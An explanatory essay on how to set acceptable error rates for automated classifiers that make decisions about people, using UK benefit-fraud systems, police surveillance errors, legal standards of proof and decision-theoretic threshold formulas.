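# Setting Acceptable Error Rates for AI Decisions About People

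## What mistakes can a classifier make about a person, and how are they counted?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Governments, police forces, companies and schools use classifiers to help decide whom to stop, investigate, detain or refuse. All classifiers make two kinds of mistakes. They pick out some people who have done nothing wrong and miss some who have. Operators can influence how many mistakes of each kind occur, and they make this choice even if they never discuss it.

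One example comes from Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Some requests are fraudulent. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, a machine-learning classifier trained on the outcomes of past requests estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an official, who decides whether to pay.

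If the model gives one request a probability of 8% and another 35%, those numbers alone don't determine whether an official should examine both, one or neither. Somebody has to set a threshold, the probability above which the system flags a request. DWP left its threshold out of the public record and withheld much of the technical detail under a freedom-of-information exemption. Police systems are often no more open. In The Conversation's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson compare the threshold to the setting on a control knob, and observe that vendors or agencies tend to set it quietly even though it determines when police action begins.

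The scores may also be wrong as probabilities. A system is well calibrated if about 70% of the people it scores at 70% have the property it looks for, and so on for other scores. Without calibration, a threshold of 70% means very little. But calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 2% of requests were fraudulent, a program that gave every request a score of 2% would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell fraudulent requests from genuine ones.

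### Four outcomes and what to divide them by

Once the threshold is set, there are four possible outcomes. A flagged fraudster is a true positive, and a flagged honest claimant is a false positive. An honest claimant whom the system passes is a true negative, and a fraudster whom it passes is a false negative.

Much of the confusion about error rates comes from dividing these counts by different totals. The false-positive rate is the share of honest people whom the system flags. Sensitivity is the share of fraudsters it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of fraudsters it misses. Calculating these rates requires knowing who was honest and who was not. An official reviewing a flagged request knows only that it was flagged, and so needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are fraudsters. That share depends on both the system and the base rate,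 which is how common fraud is among everyone screened.

### What moving the threshold does

The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, illustrated the trade-off in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. All 10,000 take a lie detector test somewhat more accurate than any real polygraph. If the threshold is set to catch most of the spies, eight spies fail, but so do 1,598 loyal employees. If the threshold on the same test is changed so that fewer people fail, only 39 loyal employees do, but eight of the ten spies pass.

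We can plot each threshold as a point on a graph, with the false-positive rate along the bottom and sensitivity up the side. The suspicious setting is at 16% and 80%, and the strict one is at about 0.4% and 20%. Joining the points for every possible threshold, from "flag nobody" in the bottom left corner to "flag everybody" in the top right, produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Flagging people at random gives a straight diagonal. A better system has a curve that bows further towards the top left corner, where it would flag all the guilty and none of the innocent.

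Analysts often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect system. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen guilty person scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. For the imaginary polygraph it was 0.90. The area is a fair summary of how well a system ranks people, but it doesn't include a threshold, so an agency can't use it to work out how many innocent people it will flag. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, found that validation studies of American youth-justice tools typically reported the area or a correlation. Two that he cites did not examine false positives or false negatives.

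Russell also points out that the curve shows which trade-offs are available, but choosing among them depends on someone's values. Developers can make that choice without noticing. He notes that common software packages often weigh the two mistakes equally unless the user changes the setting.

### One million people

In a population of 1,000,000 where 1 person in 1,000 is guilty of whatever the system looks for, 1,000 people are guilty and 999,000 are innocent. If the system has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 950 of the guilty, misses 50, and also flags 9,990 of the innocent. Out of 10,940 flags, 950 are right, so the positive predictive value is 950 ÷ 10,940, or 8.7%.

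In general, for a base rate *b*, a sensitivity *s* and a false-positive rate *f*:

positive predictive value = *sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

This system flags 1% of innocent people, yet a person it flags is about 91% likely to be innocent. An official who hears the first figure and concludes that a flagged person is 99% likely to be guilty has mistaken it for the second. The first figure, the false-positive rate, matters to an innocent person who is about to be screened. Anyone deciding how to act on a flag needs the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged person is guilty, here about 9%.

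Overall accuracy doesn't help with either. The system classifies 99.0% of the million correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would classify 99.9% correctly.

This happens because the base rate is low. Innocent people outnumber guilty ones by 999 to 1, so even a small percentage of them is a lot of people. If the same system screened a population where 1 person in 10 was guilty, it would flag 95,000 guilty people and 9,000 innocent ones, for a positive predictive value of 91%. The National Research Council made the same comparison for a weaker test, set to catch half of the deceivers. In a group of criminal suspects where half were guilty, a person who failed had an 81% chance of being deceptive, but in a group of employees where 1 in 1,000 was guilty, that chance fell to 0.4%. Good results on suspects are therefore weak evidence that a system is fit for screening the general public.

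HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, produced real figures of this kind when it looked for people who had moved abroad and kept drawing Child Benefit. It used simple data matching, without machine learning, but the errors are counted the same way. The threshold for a match was an apparent absence of twelve weeks or more in airline records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports the results of a 2024 pilot on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. HMRC investigated 4,183 matches and found 2,245 of those claimants ineligible. The other 1,938 either proved eligible or dropped out after a check of payroll records. So the match flagged roughly 1% of eligible claimants, but 46% of the people it flagged were eligible.

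Before the wider rollout in 2025, HMRC estimated that the eligible claimants affected by it would be under 1% of all recipients. The actual number was 14,156, which was within that estimate at about 0.2% of the 6.9 million families on the benefit, but these claimants were 59% of the people whose payments HMRC stopped.

### A better system or a different threshold

Suppose the false-positive rate in the million-person example falls from 1% to 0.1% while sensitivity stays at 95%. The system then flags 999 innocent people alongside the 950 guilty ones, and the chance that a flagged person is guilty rises to about 49%. This requires a better system. An operator who has only the old one can also reach 0.1% by raising the threshold, but will miss more of the guilty.

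How many more guilty people the test misses depends on the shape of the ROC curve. The National Research Council assumed in its calculations that the scores of guilty and innocent people follow two bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, sensitivity in the example drops from 95% to about 81%.

| | Guilty flagged | Guilty missed | Innocent flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
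| Original system | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Better system, false-positive rate 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 999 | 48.7% |
| Original system, higher threshold | 811 | 189 | 999 | 44.8% |

Raising the threshold spares 8,991 innocent people but lets 139 more guilty ones go. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. The better system spares the same 8,991 people without letting any more guilty ones go, so its only drawback is the cost of building it. Its operator could instead set it to spare slightly fewer innocent people and catch more guilty ones, which would still reduce both kinds of mistake.

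HMRC's payroll check is one example of an improvement. A claimant who seems to have left the country but is still drawing wages from a British employer has probably not emigrated, and airline data alone cannot show this. In the pilot, experienced staff made the check before contacting anyone, and it removed 527 people. For the 2025 rollout HMRC had to rely on temporary staff, judged the check too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process. After calls from claimants rose sharply that October, HMRC brought back a simpler version, which restored 5,327 suspended payments. If HMRC had instead raised the cut-off from twelve weeks' absence to, say, thirty, it would also have spared many eligible people, such as those on long family visits, but it would have missed some recent emigrants.

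### Counting mistakes in practice

The worked example assumes that someone knows who is guilty. Agencies rarely do, and their figures depend on how they find out. HMRC ended payments to claimants who did not answer its letters, so an eligible parent who never replied could be counted as a correct flag. The figures also depend on when they are measured. Marks (2026), a letter from HMRC's chief executive to a parliamentary committee, gives month-by-month results for the rollout. In December 2025, 8% of closed cases had been found ineligible. The figure was 41% by February and had settled at 39% by July. Eligible people had mostly been confirmed early, while ineligible cases took longer to confirm, and some of those were later reclassified as eligible when claimants asked for a reconsideration. The programme's positive predictive value, as measured in December, was therefore about a fifth of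 the eventual figure.

False negatives are even harder to count, because nobody complains about having been missed. HMRC investigated only the claimants flagged using travel data, so its results give no estimate of sensitivity. DWP does better by also sending officials a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, according to its fairness assessment of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). The officials do not see the risk rating or know that the model made the referral, which makes it harder for them to simply agree with it.

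From this sampling, DWP calculates that the model is 2.9 times better at finding fraud than random selection. That multiple alone does not give a positive predictive value. If 1% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, 2.9% of the flagged ones would be; if 20% were, 58% would be. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that officials rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years. Getting a positive predictive value from this figure would require dividing it by the number of requests flagged, but DWP withholds the scale of the tool's use.

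### What a flag sets in motion

Two systems with the same error rates can treat innocent people very differently. A wrong flag from the advances model usually delays an honest claimant by a day, the median for flagged requests that an official later approved. In HMRC's 2025 rollout, the letter asking for evidence of residence also told the claimant that payments had already stopped, although HMRC called this an enquiry. Since March 2026, claimants have had a month to reply before any suspension. This change did not affect how many eligible people were flagged, but it removed much of the harm to them.

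A low positive predictive value can be acceptable when a flag only starts an inquiry, provided that the inquiry is a good one. Of the 10,940 people flagged in the million-person example, 8.7% are guilty, compared with 0.1% of the whole million. If those flagged go through a second check with the same error rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 902 guilty and 100 innocent people will be flagged again, so 90% of those flagged twice are guilty. But a reviewer who relies on the same records as the system will tend to repeat its mistakes. The National Research Council noted that medical screening generally relies either on a very accurate test or on a more accurate follow-up, and that the polygraph had neither. It advised that if agencies screened staff with polygraphs at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation, never directly to action against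 an employee.

DWP draws the same line in its public statements. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what proportion investigators had upheld. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it uses no such model to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and it gave no referral figures. A month later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

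An inquiry can itself be a serious harm. Lungu and Johnson recount that in Baltimore in October 2025, a surveillance system mistook a crisp packet in the pocket of a 17-year-old, Taki Allen, for a gun. Police drew their weapons, forced him to his knees and handcuffed him before they searched him and discovered the mistake. A positive predictive value of 8.7% might be ample reason to reread a benefit form, but it is a much weaker reason to point a gun at someone and falls far below the standard of proof for a criminal conviction.

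## How sure must a court be before it acts against someone?

In American law, what officials may do to a person depends on how sure they are about that person. To stop someone briefly and pat them down for weapons, a police officer needs only reasonable suspicion, which must rest on specific facts the officer can state. Arresting someone or searching a home takes probable cause, a reasonable ground for believing that the person committed a crime or that the home contains evidence of one. An appeals court in Washington, D.C. has held that, despite the name, the officer's belief need not be more likely true than false.

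Courts require stronger evidence at trial. The plaintiff in an ordinary civil case must prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely true than not. Some graver civil cases require clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Britain has similar rules. Police there can stop and search people on reasonable grounds for suspicion, and civil courts decide on the "balance of probabilities", another name for the preponderance standard (Ross, *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, 2024).

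Courts express all of these standards in words. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey of 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who were asked to express six of the standards as percentages. The standard deviation in the last column measures how widely their answers varied around the average.

| Standard | What it allows | Average answer | Standard deviation |
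|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief stop and a pat-down for weapons | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search | 50% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil judgments | 54% | 5.4 points |
| Substantial probability | Some detention before trial | 55% | 17.6 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending parental rights, or committing someone to a mental hospital | 73% | 10.6 points |
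| Beyond a reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% | 7.0 points |

When surveyed, judges have on average said that proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires about 90% certainty. Rita Simon and Linda Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971) reports an average of 8.9 out of 10 from about 400 judges, and C.M.A. McCauliff got about 90% from federal judges ten years later. But individual judges disagreed. In McCauliff's survey, 14 chose 80%, 56 chose 90% and 21 chose 100%, according to *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019).

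Judges disagree much more about the lower standards. Reasonable suspicion averaged 42% in the recent survey but only about 30% in McCauliff's. The standard deviation in the recent survey was 22.5 points, so two of its judges picked at random would typically be about 25 points apart. Answers varied most for reasonable suspicion, probable cause and substantial probability, which judges apply without juries. These standards govern stops, searches, arrests and pretrial detention, where police and courts also use facial recognition and risk scores. The judges were a convenience sample drawn from training courses, so the exact averages deserve less weight than the size of the disagreement.

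Jurors may not see much difference between the civil and criminal standards. The 69 Illinois jurors in Simon and Mahan's study put reasonable doubt at 7.9 out of 10 and preponderance at 7.3. Judges put them at 8.9 and 6.1.

### Who bears the risk of a mistake

In 1967 a family court judge in New York found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge agreed with the boy's lawyer that the evidence did not prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases. The boy was sent to a training school for at least 18 months and possibly for six years. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the finding in *In re Winship* (1970), holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt for any criminal charge, against a child or an adult. The Court reasoned that an accused person could lose both liberty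 and a good name, and that the public needs to trust that courts do not convict people whose guilt is in doubt.

Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed, and wrote separately to explain what a standard of proof does. Courts cannot know for certain what happened, so under any standard they will convict some innocent people and acquit some guilty ones. A higher standard means fewer wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals. He wrote that the choice of standard should therefore "reflect an assessment of the comparative social disutility of each". When two private parties argue over money, a mistake in either direction is about equally bad, so the preponderance standard is fair to both. In a criminal trial, Harlan thought it far worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. The operator of a classifier makes the same trade-off between errors when moving its threshold.

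Nine years later, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court had to choose a standard for a case between these two. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Texas Supreme Court had ruled that a preponderance was enough, and Addington argued for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The justices chose clear and convincing evidence. They rejected a preponderance because it divides the risk of error about equally between the two sides, and someone facing indefinite confinement "should not be asked to share equally with society the risk of error".

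The justices had several reasons for stopping short of the criminal standard. Commitment is not a punishment. Doctors and relatives continue to see the patient and can get a wrong decision corrected. Releasing someone who is seriously ill can also harm that person, whereas a guilty defendant only gains from a wrongful acquittal. They also doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a person was both ill and dangerous.

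This final reason rests on the weakness of the evidence, and relying on it alone would be dangerous. An agency with a poor classifier could also say that nobody can meet a high standard with the data available, and ask for a lower one. The argument had some force in *Addington* because the justices believed that leaving very ill people untreated was itself a serious harm. When inaction would not cause that kind of harm, weak evidence is a reason to leave people alone.

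*Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) concerned a New York law that let judges permanently end parents' rights over their children on a preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court again required clear and convincing evidence. Parents who wrongly lose such a case lose their child for good, whereas if the state wrongly loses, the child stays in foster care and the state can try again. The dissenting justices accepted that a standard of proof distributes the risk of error, but thought New York had already struck a reasonable balance between the parents' interests and the child's.

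In these cases the required certainty rises with the gravity of what the state proposes to do, but other factors also matter. In *Jones v. United States* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court allowed indefinite commitment on only a preponderance of the evidence for people acquitted of crimes because of insanity. They faced the same kind of confinement as Addington, but they had already committed a criminal act, so there was less danger of locking someone up for being eccentric. A hearing within 50 days also gave those who had recovered an early chance of release.

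Most decisions about benefits never come to trial. For administrative decisions like these, American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that the government could stop disability payments before giving the recipient a full hearing. The test has three factors:

1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. How likely the current procedure is to take it away wrongly, and how much extra safeguards would help.
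3. The government's own interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The test doesn't bind HMRC, but its questions fit the Child Benefit suspensions well. A family stood to lose regular income, and the payroll check would have prevented many of the mistakes but needed skilled staff. *Mathews* doesn't set how much weight each factor gets, so two judges could apply it carefully and still disagree, as the justices did in *Santosky*.

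### Should reasonable doubt have a number?

In a 2004 case in Washington, D.C., the only evidence against a boy accused of robbery was the victim's identification. She rated her certainty as "seven or eight" on a scale of one to ten. The appeals court overturned the finding of guilt by two votes to one. The majority relied partly on Simon and Mahan's survey, from which it concluded that very few judges would convict at 80% and none at 70%. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". One weakness in the majority's comparison is that witnesses who feel 75% sure may not be right 75% of the time.

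Courts have mostly refused to give a number, and some discourage any definition. In *Cage v. Louisiana* (1990) the Supreme Court rejected jury instructions that explained reasonable doubt with phrases such as "grave uncertainty". Four years later, in *Victor v. Nebraska*, it decided that disputed wording was acceptable if the instructions as a whole required no less proof than due process does. Pi and colleagues point out that this test is circular, because due process requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

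Judges and legal scholars have given reasons for not putting a number on how sure a court must be. Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Wigmore, who observed that nobody had found a way to measure how strongly a person believes something. Judge Richard Posner thought probabilities were useful to investors and gamblers but unlikely to help a jury. The law professor Laurence Tribe objected on principle to a court announcing how much doubt it would tolerate when convicting people.

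Pi and colleagues want to define "reasonable doubt" with a number, mainly because jurors who understand the phrase differently can reach different verdicts on the same evidence. They rely heavily on experiments by Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton (1985), who gave mock jurors the same case with different instructions. Some jurors read ordinary legal definitions of the three trial standards, and others were told to be 51%, 71% or 91% sure. The table shows how often the jurors found for the plaintiff or prosecution.

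| Standard | Legal definition | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 31% | 66% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 38% | 52% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 43% | 31% |

A stricter standard of proof should make jurors less willing to find against the defendant. In Kagehiro and Stanton's research, it did so when the standard was expressed as a percentage, but not when it was expressed as a legal definition. The differences between the definitions ran in the wrong direction, though they were not statistically significant. When jurors were given both a definition and a percentage, the benefit of the percentage disappeared.

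In a 1976 experiment by Norbert Kerr and colleagues, described in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, 645 students read different verbal definitions of reasonable doubt, and those given the strictest definition were the least likely to convict. Words can evidently make some difference, so Pi and colleagues go too far in concluding that verbal standards have no measurable effect on jurors. The argument for using a number is that words leave each juror to guess how much certainty is enough. Jurors might still misapply a number, but Pi and colleagues suggest that if jurors reliably aimed too low, courts could state a higher figure to compensate.

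Someone must turn "reasonable doubt" into a numerical threshold before a classifier can apply it. Wigmore's difficulty is also easier to deal with when using a classifier, because an agency can test whether its system's scores are well calibrated, whereas nobody can measure how sure a juror is.

### One standard for murder and petty theft?

Criminal courts use the same standard whether the charge is murder or stealing a chocolate bar. This is odd if standards should reflect the harm of mistakes, because a wrongful conviction could send one defendant to prison for decades and leave the other with a £100 fine. Treason is one old exception. English law long required two eyewitnesses for a conviction, and the U.S. Constitution still has a version of the rule.

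One defence of a single standard of proof is that everyone should be equal before the law. Another is that the public might stop trusting convictions for crimes with a lower standard. Ross thinks both arguments have some force but neither settles the matter. Many countries try serious crimes before a jury and minor ones before a judge alone, and people still accept the results.

Flexible standards have problems too. Suppose the standard for each crime depended on all the consequences of convicting and acquitting. If murderers were especially likely to kill again, wrongly acquitting one would be very harmful, so the standard for murder would have to fall, perhaps below the standard for petty theft. Ross finds this perverse. He would let a harsher punishment raise the standard but would never let the danger of freeing a guilty person lower it. For example, he thinks a country that punishes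 theft by cutting off a hand should demand stronger proof than one that imposes a fine.

Ross treats the two risks differently because a conviction is a public act of blame. A court that convicts someone invites the whole community to blame them, so it needs evidence strong enough for people to believe they are guilty. When it acquits someone, it makes no promise about what they will do next. Ross contrasts this with quarantine during a deadly epidemic, when a 50% chance of infection might be enough to confine someone, because nobody is accusing them of anything. Critics who care equally about the victims of future crimes may not accept that those victims' safety should count for nothing in setting the standard.

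The distinction between blaming someone and managing risk is still useful for automated decisions. A university that finds a student guilty of cheating is blaming the student, while an agency that asks a random sample of claimants for a payslip is managing risk. Many automated flags fall somewhere between the two, especially if the letter that follows reads like an accusation.

It is hard to tell whether courts already adjust the standard of proof without admitting it. Simon and Mahan asked judges how probable guilt would have to be for each of 14 crimes, and the answers barely differed. People may decide differently in practice. Ross cites research showing that English juries convicted more often after the death penalty and transportation to the colonies were removed as sentences. Jurors may have wanted less proof when the punishment was milder, or they may earlier have acquitted people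 they believed guilty to spare them a punishment they thought unjust.

Legislators could never write a separate standard for every defendant, so the most flexible schemes used to be impractical. Ross notes that algorithms might change this. A benefits agency could easily set one threshold for querying a £50 overpayment and a much higher one for suspending a family's entire income. It could also set different thresholds for people facing the same consequence, which would be much harder to defend.

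### A standard of proof is not an error rate

A 90% standard of proof requires a person to be at least 90% likely to be guilty, which a 10% false-positive rate does not ensure. In the million-person example, even a 1% false-positive rate left a flagged person about 9% likely to be guilty, well below every figure the judges gave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) uses the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for confusing the false-positive rate with the probability that a flagged person is innocent.

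You can't work out a court's false-positive rate from its standard of proof either. Suppose a court convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely, and its estimates are well calibrated. It tries 1,000 people, 500 of whom are innocent. It convicts 400 people who are on average 95% likely to be guilty, so 20 of them are innocent, and its false-positive rate is 20 out of 500, or 4%. A second court with the same standard and equally well-calibrated estimates could have a different rate if more or fewer of its defendants were innocent.

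In the second court, prosecutors have already dropped the weak cases. Only 50 defendants are innocent, but the evidence against many of them looks strong. This court convicts 800 people who are on average 97% likely to be guilty, so 24 of them are innocent. Its false-positive rate is therefore 24 out of 50, or 48%, even though a higher share of its convictions are correct than in the first court.

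For a classifier, the closest equivalent to a standard of proof is the threshold on a well-calibrated score, because both set the minimum confidence needed to act against a particular person. The positive predictive value is an average over everyone flagged, so a system whose flags are right 90% of the time may still flag many people whose scores are just above a 60% threshold.

Even a threshold of 90% would not give people the chance to respond that they get in a trial. A court reaches its level of confidence after both sides have produced evidence and challenged each other's, whereas a classifier calculates its score from whatever data it receives, often before the person knows that anyone is checking. Some people with a score of 90% would have a complete answer if asked, as did the Child Benefit claimants who were still drawing wages from a British employer. A high score can justify asking,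 but the agency must consider the answer before it can claim the kind of confidence a court has.

HMRC stopped people's payments before checking with them, and only about 41% turned out to be ineligible. American judges associated roughly that level of certainty with reasonable suspicion, which justifies only a brief stop and a pat-down.

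## How do the harms of each mistake translate into a threshold?

Whether 41% certainty is enough to stop a family's Child Benefit depends on how the harm of a wrong suspension compares with that of continuing to pay someone who has emigrated. In 1968 the American law professor John Kaplan published a formula that turns such a comparison into a required probability. Alan Cullison independently reached a similar result at about the same time, according to Jellema's *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2025).

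### From four values to a threshold

Somebody first has to put a value on each of the four possible outcomes. Let U(TP) be the value of acting against a guilty person (a true positive), U(FP) the value of acting against an innocent one, U(FN) the value of leaving a guilty person alone and U(TN) the value of leaving an innocent person alone. If *p* is the probability of guilt, the two choices have these expected values:

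- Act: *p* × U(TP) + (1 − *p*) × U(FP)
- Leave alone: *p* × U(FN) + (1 − *p*) × U(TN)

Acting is better when the first line is larger than the second, which happens when

*p* × [U(TP) − U(FN)] > (1 − *p*) × [U(TN) − U(FP)]

The right-hand bracket is the loss from acting against an innocent person rather than leaving them alone. Call it D1. The left-hand bracket, D2, is the loss from failing to act against a guilty one. Rearranging gives the rule. Act only if

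*p* > D1 ÷ (D1 + D2)

The cost ratio in this formula is D1 ÷ D2. If the two losses are equal, the ratio is 1 and the threshold is 50%. A ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 90%, a ratio of 10 gives 90.9%, and a ratio of 99 gives 99%.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so high stakes alone don't justify a high threshold. If both harms double, the threshold stays the same. Kaplow makes this point about criminal trials in *Burden of proof*. A serious crime also makes a wrongful acquittal worse, so how much a defendant stands to lose is not enough to justify the strict criminal standard, although people often defend it that way.

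Kaplan's version used only the harms of the two mistakes. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* says a court should convict if *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. This matches the longer formula if both correct outcomes count as zero, but they may have other values. Jellema gives an example from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, who valued a correct acquittal at 0, a correct conviction at 1, a wrongful acquittal at −1 and a wrongful conviction at −10. Kaplan's formula gives a threshold of 91%, while the longer formula, with D1 at 10 and D2 at 2, gives 83%. Other scholars who also called a wrongful conviction ten times worse, but valued the correct outcomes differently, got thresholds from 55% to 95%.

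Saying that one mistake is "ten times worse" than the other is therefore not enough to set a threshold. The ratio even depends on where the scale's zero is, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Subtracting 10 from each of Lillquist's values changes the two mistakes to −11 and −20, so one is now less than twice as bad as the other. The threshold is still 83%, because the formula uses the difference in value between each mistake and the correct decision the official could have made instead, and those differences haven't changed.

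For some values there is no threshold. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, notes that if a penalty is too harsh even for the guilty, the best choice is never to impose it, however strong the evidence. Laurence Tribe objected that convicting an innocent person might be worse on weak evidence than on strong evidence, and that if the harms depend on *p* in this way, there may be no single threshold. DeKay shows that there is still exactly one, provided that the harms change linearly with *p*.

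The formula also needs the right probability. In *Problems with Probability*, Casey and Niblett imagine a cyclist who swerves to avoid a speeding car and sues a delivery company. Image software gives an 80% chance that the number plate belonged to the company's driver. Another program, trained on past judgments, gives an 80% chance that a court would class the driver as an employee. They think a court could reasonably apply a 50% threshold to the first number, which concerns a fact, but not to the second, which reflects how often judges have ruled that way. A fraud model trained on officials' past decisions may likewise give the chance that an official would reject a request rather than the chance that the request is fraudulent.

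### The same threshold can produce any ratio of mistakes

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many legal scholars have taken this maxim, known as Blackstone's ratio, to mean that jurors should be at least 91% sure of guilt before they convict. That follows if Blackstone meant that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and if correct verdicts count as zero. But DeKay points out that a 91% threshold won't necessarily lead to ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. That ratio, like a court's false-positive rate, also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well the evidence separates them from the innocent.

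Suppose three courts each try 1,000 people, estimate each defendant's probability of guilt with perfect calibration, and convict anyone whose probability is above 90.9%. The courts differ only in how many defendants have each probability of guilt.

| Defendants at 95% | At 60% | At 10% | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 300 | 20 | 210 |
| 700 | 100 | 200 | 35 | 80 |
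| 900 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 35 |

The first court convicts the 400 people with a 95% probability of guilt, 20 of whom (5%) are innocent. It acquits everyone else, including 180 guilty people from the 60% group and 30 from the 10% group. That is about ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, but only by coincidence. The second court makes about two wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, and the third wrongly convicts more people than it wrongly acquits.

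The second court could reach ten to one by acquitting about 186 of the people at 95%. That would spare about nine innocent people and free another 177 guilty ones. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, sparing those nine justifies freeing only about 93 guilty people, so the court would make things worse by its own values. DeKay concludes that aiming for a ratio of errors is a mistake.

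Another aim is to minimize the total number of mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a 50% threshold does this for any mix of cases. In the first court, using that threshold would mean also convicting the 300 people who are 60% likely to be guilty. This would reduce total mistakes from 230 to 170 but increase wrongful convictions from 20 to 140.

### How strong must the evidence be?

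Kaplan's threshold applies to the probability of guilt after an official has considered all the evidence. An agency buying a classifier may want to know how much the classifier's output must add to what the agency already knows. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of seeing the evidence if the person is guilty by the probability of seeing it if they are innocent. Even evidence that turns up in only 1 guilty person in 100 has a likelihood ratio of 10 if it turns up in 1 innocent person in 1,000.

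The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds of guilt after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, uses this to restate the threshold as a required strength of evidence. For a base rate *b*, act only if

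likelihood ratio > (1 − *b*)/*b* × D1/D2

In the earlier million-person example, 1 person in 1,000 was guilty, and the system flagged 95% of guilty people and 1% of innocent ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 95. If a false positive is 10 times as harmful as a false negative, acting on a flag requires a likelihood ratio above 999 × 10, or 9,990, so the flag is about a hundred times too weak. If 1 person in 10 were guilty, the requirement would be 9 × 10, or 90, and the same flag would be just strong enough.

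When acting does little harm and failing to act is disastrous, it can be right to act on everyone, whatever the evidence about each person. Kaplow gives the example of a treatment that would save the life of anyone who has a certain disease and would do anyone else harm equal to a hundredth of that benefit. If one patient in five has the disease, the required likelihood ratio is 4 × 0.01, or 0.04. Even an uninformative test has a likelihood ratio of 1, which is above that threshold, so doctors should skip the test and treat everybody. By the same reasoning, an agency might do better to send every claimant a reminder to report changes than to pick recipients with a classifier.

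### A ceiling on the false-positive rate

An agency might instead require that a certain share of its flags be right. If it wants a positive predictive value of at least *v* from a system with sensitivity *s*, the false-positive rate *f* must satisfy

*f* ≤ *s* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

For a sensitivity of 95%, this gives the following ceilings.

| Base rate | Half of flags must be right | 10 in 11 flags must be right |
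|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.095% | 0.0095% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.96% | 0.096% |
| 1 in 10 | 10.6% | 1.06% |

If 1 person in 1,000 is guilty, a false-positive rate of 1% is more than ten times too high for even half the flags to be right. Raising the threshold to get under the ceiling also lowers the ceiling, because the system then catches fewer guilty people. When the original system's false-positive rate was cut to 0.1% this way, its sensitivity fell to 81%, and the ceiling for *v* = 50% fell to 0.081%.

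The second column uses 10 in 11, or 90.9%, because that is the threshold when acting against an innocent person does ten times as much harm as acting against a guilty one prevents. But a positive predictive value of 90.9% is a much weaker requirement than a threshold of 90.9%. A system exactly at the ceiling of 0.0095% would flag 950 guilty people and 95 innocent ones. At that ratio of harms, the 95 wrong flags cancel out all the good from the 950 right ones. The agency would do equally well with no system, and would save the cost of running it.

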